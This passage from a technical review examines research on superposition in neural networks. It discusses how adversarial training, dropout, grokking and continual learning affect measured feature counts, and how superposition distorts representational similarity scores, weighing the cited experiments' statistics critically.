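| ResNet-18, deep layers | Increase, up to fourfold |

Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. They describe an abundance regime, in which a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, and a scarcity regime, in which a network without spare capacity drops features. Consistent with this, the increase in ResNet-18's deep layers disappeared when they cut the network to a quarter of its width.

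To test the pattern, they fitted a straight line for each setting, relating the count to the strength of the attacks used in training. They ranked tasks with two, three, five and ten classes from 1 to 4. Each step up in rank lowered the slope by 0.745, with a standard error of 0.122. At an attack strength of 0.3, the strongest they list, each step lowers the count by about 22 percent of the original count. Wider networks had higher slopes.

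These statistics are less certain than they look. A straight line fits the three-class results poorly, because they rise and then fall. The fits also pool counts from clean and attacked inputs to the same networks, and these counts are not independent. The slopes for ResNet-18 come from only four widths and approach 80 at double width. At an attack strength of 0.3, a slope of 80 would multiply the count by 25, far above the fourfold increase in the table, so the CIFAR-10 attacks were presumably much weaker. Some two-class MLPs also had fewer effective features than three-class ones, which contradicts the overall pattern.

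With a fixed penalty, F also depends on the size of the activations, which adversarial training can change. Bereska and colleagues don't mention rescaling the activations before training the autoencoders. A difference in scale would not obviously produce opposite effects in narrow and wide networks, but it could explain part of either effect.

### Whether a feature count can test the claim

The hypothesis that attacks exploit interference is about overlapping directions, but several of the measures do not depend on the angles between directions.

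| Experiment | Measure | True features known | Depends on angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy models, Gorton and Lewis | Frobenius ratio | Yes | No |
| Toy models, Gorton and Lewis | Off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis | Autoencoder reconstruction error | No | Only indirectly |
| Classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues | Overlaps between class directions | Yes, if classes count as features | Yes |
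| MLPs, CNNs and ResNet-18, Bereska and colleagues | Effective features | No | No, once the latents are fixed |

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and 40 equally used features with orthogonal directions. If adversarial training adds another 40 features and all 80 are orthogonal, F doubles and the number of features per neuron, ψ, rises from 0.4 to 0.8, but there is still no overlap for an attacker to exploit. An increase in F is therefore evidence of more interference only if ψ is above 1. Bereska and colleagues mostly report counts relative to ordinary training, which don't show whether ψ is above 1.

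F can also stay the same while the network becomes more robust to attack. Training could rotate the features that decide the answer away from those an attacker can easily change, without adding or dropping any. It could also increase the margin between the scores of competing classes, so the same interference no longer changes the prediction.

Bereska and colleagues' results are good evidence against the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of features. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that attacks exploit interference, because that claim could be true even if robust networks have more features. Bereska and colleagues say that the causal connection has not yet been established.

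The experimental results also conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Gorton and Lewis found reduced superposition in toy models with five times as many features as dimensions and in networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Both tasks are demanding for the networks' size, so Bereska and colleagues would also expect fewer features in these cases. A more direct test would measure F, the class overlaps and the form of successful attacks in the same networks before and after adversarial training.

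### Dropout, compressed programs and grokking

Bereska and colleagues also used F to study three other aspects of training, in experiments they describe as preliminary. They estimated the features with sparse autoencoders in all three.

The first was dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Earlier work had shown that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because a network has to spread each feature over several neurons to protect it. Bereska and colleagues trained small MLPs on the sparse parity task described earlier and found that stronger dropout steadily reduced F, by up to half. They suggest that storing each feature redundantly leaves room for fewer features. F fell by a smaller proportion in wider networks, which fits this explanation.

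However, accuracy also fell. A network that no longer solves one of the three parity problems needs fewer features, whether or not it stores them redundantly. Comparing only networks that still solve the whole task would distinguish between these explanations.

The second was the compression of the reversing and sorting programs described earlier, where ψ never rose above 1. Transformers trained from scratch on the two tasks converged to the same counts as the compiled programs, which suggests that the counts depend more on the tasks than on how the programs were compiled. The matrix W that compresses the activations is known, so W^T W would show directly how much the original 45 directions overlap after compression, which ψ does not.

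The third was grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Bereska and colleagues trained a network with 48 hidden neurons to add two numbers modulo 53, using 40 percent of the possible pairs. F fell sharply when the network began to generalise. They interpret this as the network replacing a large table of memorised answers with a compact rule.

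F also had a correlation of 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, which measures a model's complexity by how the loss changes around its trained weights. The coefficient declined smoothly, without the sharp fall seen in F. Two quantities that both decline during a training run will often be highly correlated, so the timing of the fall is more informative than the correlation. The run used a single random seed. Repeating it with other seeds, and with activations rescaled at each checkpoint, would show whether the fall is reliable and not caused by a change in scale.

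### Forgetting in continual learning

Interference could also cause networks to forget. In continual learning, a network learns tasks one after another, and training on a new task can damage what it learned before. If two features share a direction, an update meant for one also changes the other.

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, studied this with known features. A fixed random network turns a sparse list of feature values into an input, and a fixed rule assigns its class. Each task uses its own set of features. A trainable encoder maps the inputs to fewer dimensions than the task has features, and a classifier predicts the class from the result. Training also includes some stored examples from earlier tasks.

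To find a feature's direction w_i, the researchers give the encoder an input containing only that feature and record the output. They use the length of this vector, R_i = ‖w_i‖, as the strength of the representation and treat a fall in R_i as forgetting. They measure overlap by s_i, the per-feature squared overlap used in the toy model.

Sparser features overlapped more. Overlap dipped when a new task began and then rose again, and it trended upward over the whole series. The researchers then fitted an equation to predict the change in R_i from R_i, s_i and the time since the feature first appeared. Weakly represented features with high overlap lost the most strength, especially soon after they first appeared. Strong features resisted forgetting even when they overlapped heavily with others.

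The measure s_i depends on scale, so part of the rise in overlap over time could come from longer directions and not from smaller angles between them. Feature capacity avoids this problem, and it can be computed from the same two quantities:

C_i = R_i² / (R_i² + s_i).

With s_i = 1, a feature of strength 0.5 has a capacity of 0.2, while one of strength 2 has a capacity of 0.8. The features that Wasilewski and colleagues found most vulnerable are therefore those with low capacity. A useful next step would be to test whether capacity alone predicts forgetting. If it does, one scale-independent measure could replace two that depend on scale.

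The fitted equation can include powers and products of the three variables up to degree 10, which gives 286 possible terms. Equations this flexible are often unreliable where there are few data, so this one warrants caution. The researchers also measured forgetting by the length of a direction, but a shorter direction need not mean lower accuracy if the classifier adjusts to it.

They also measured each task's effective rank, an entropy-based count of the dimensions its activations occupy. Tasks with sparser features had a higher effective rank, which they interpret as broader use of the network's capacity. But a task's effective rank was similar whether or not the network had been trained on it, so the difference may come more from the inputs than from learning.

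### Comparing the representations of two networks

Superposition can also distort comparisons between networks. Researchers often test whether two networks represent the same things by giving both the same inputs and comparing their activations. Two common scores, representational similarity analysis and linear centered kernel alignment, measure whether inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other.

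In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu and colleagues calculate what these scores measure when both networks represent the same known features. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, both scores approach

tr(G_a G_b) / √(tr(G_a²) tr(G_b²)),

where G_a and G_b are the two networks' Gram matrices. This is the cosine similarity between the matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers. The score therefore depends on how the networks arrange their features as well as on which features they represent.

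The pentagon is an extreme example. Suppose one network places five features around the circle in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and another places them in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The first row of the Gram matrix is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 in the first network and 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 in the second. The dot product of these rows is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, and the same is true of the other rows. The similarity score is therefore exactly zero, even though both networks represent the same five features with the same total overlap and the same capacities.

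For two independent random arrangements of d features in m dimensions, the expected score is about m/(m + d). Under the earlier rule of thumb, 46 neurons are roughly enough to recover 1,000 features when ten are present at once. Two such networks representing identical features would score only about 0.04. Two networks with 200 neurons each that share only half of their 1,000 features would score about 0.08, so the pair with less in common would appear more similar. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in their simulations.

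Random arrangements are close to a worst case. The transfer of attacks between classifiers showed that networks trained on similar data can learn similar Gram matrices, and networks that do would score higher than random arrangements.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing recovered features instead of activations. In simulations, an autoencoder trained on the true feature values brought the similarity close to 1 wherever the layer was wide enough for recovery. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, trained only on activations, produced much of the same increase.

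Liu and colleagues then compared two pretrained vision models, DINO and CLIP, whose true features are unknown. For most pairs of layers, the sparse autoencoder latents of one model predicted the other model's activations better than its raw activations did. They regard this as consistent with superposition in both models. However, they trained these autoencoders partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other model's latents, which is almost the same task as the test. There were also twice as many latents as raw activations, and the latents were a nonlinear function of those activations. The latents could therefore have predicted better even if neither model had any superposition.
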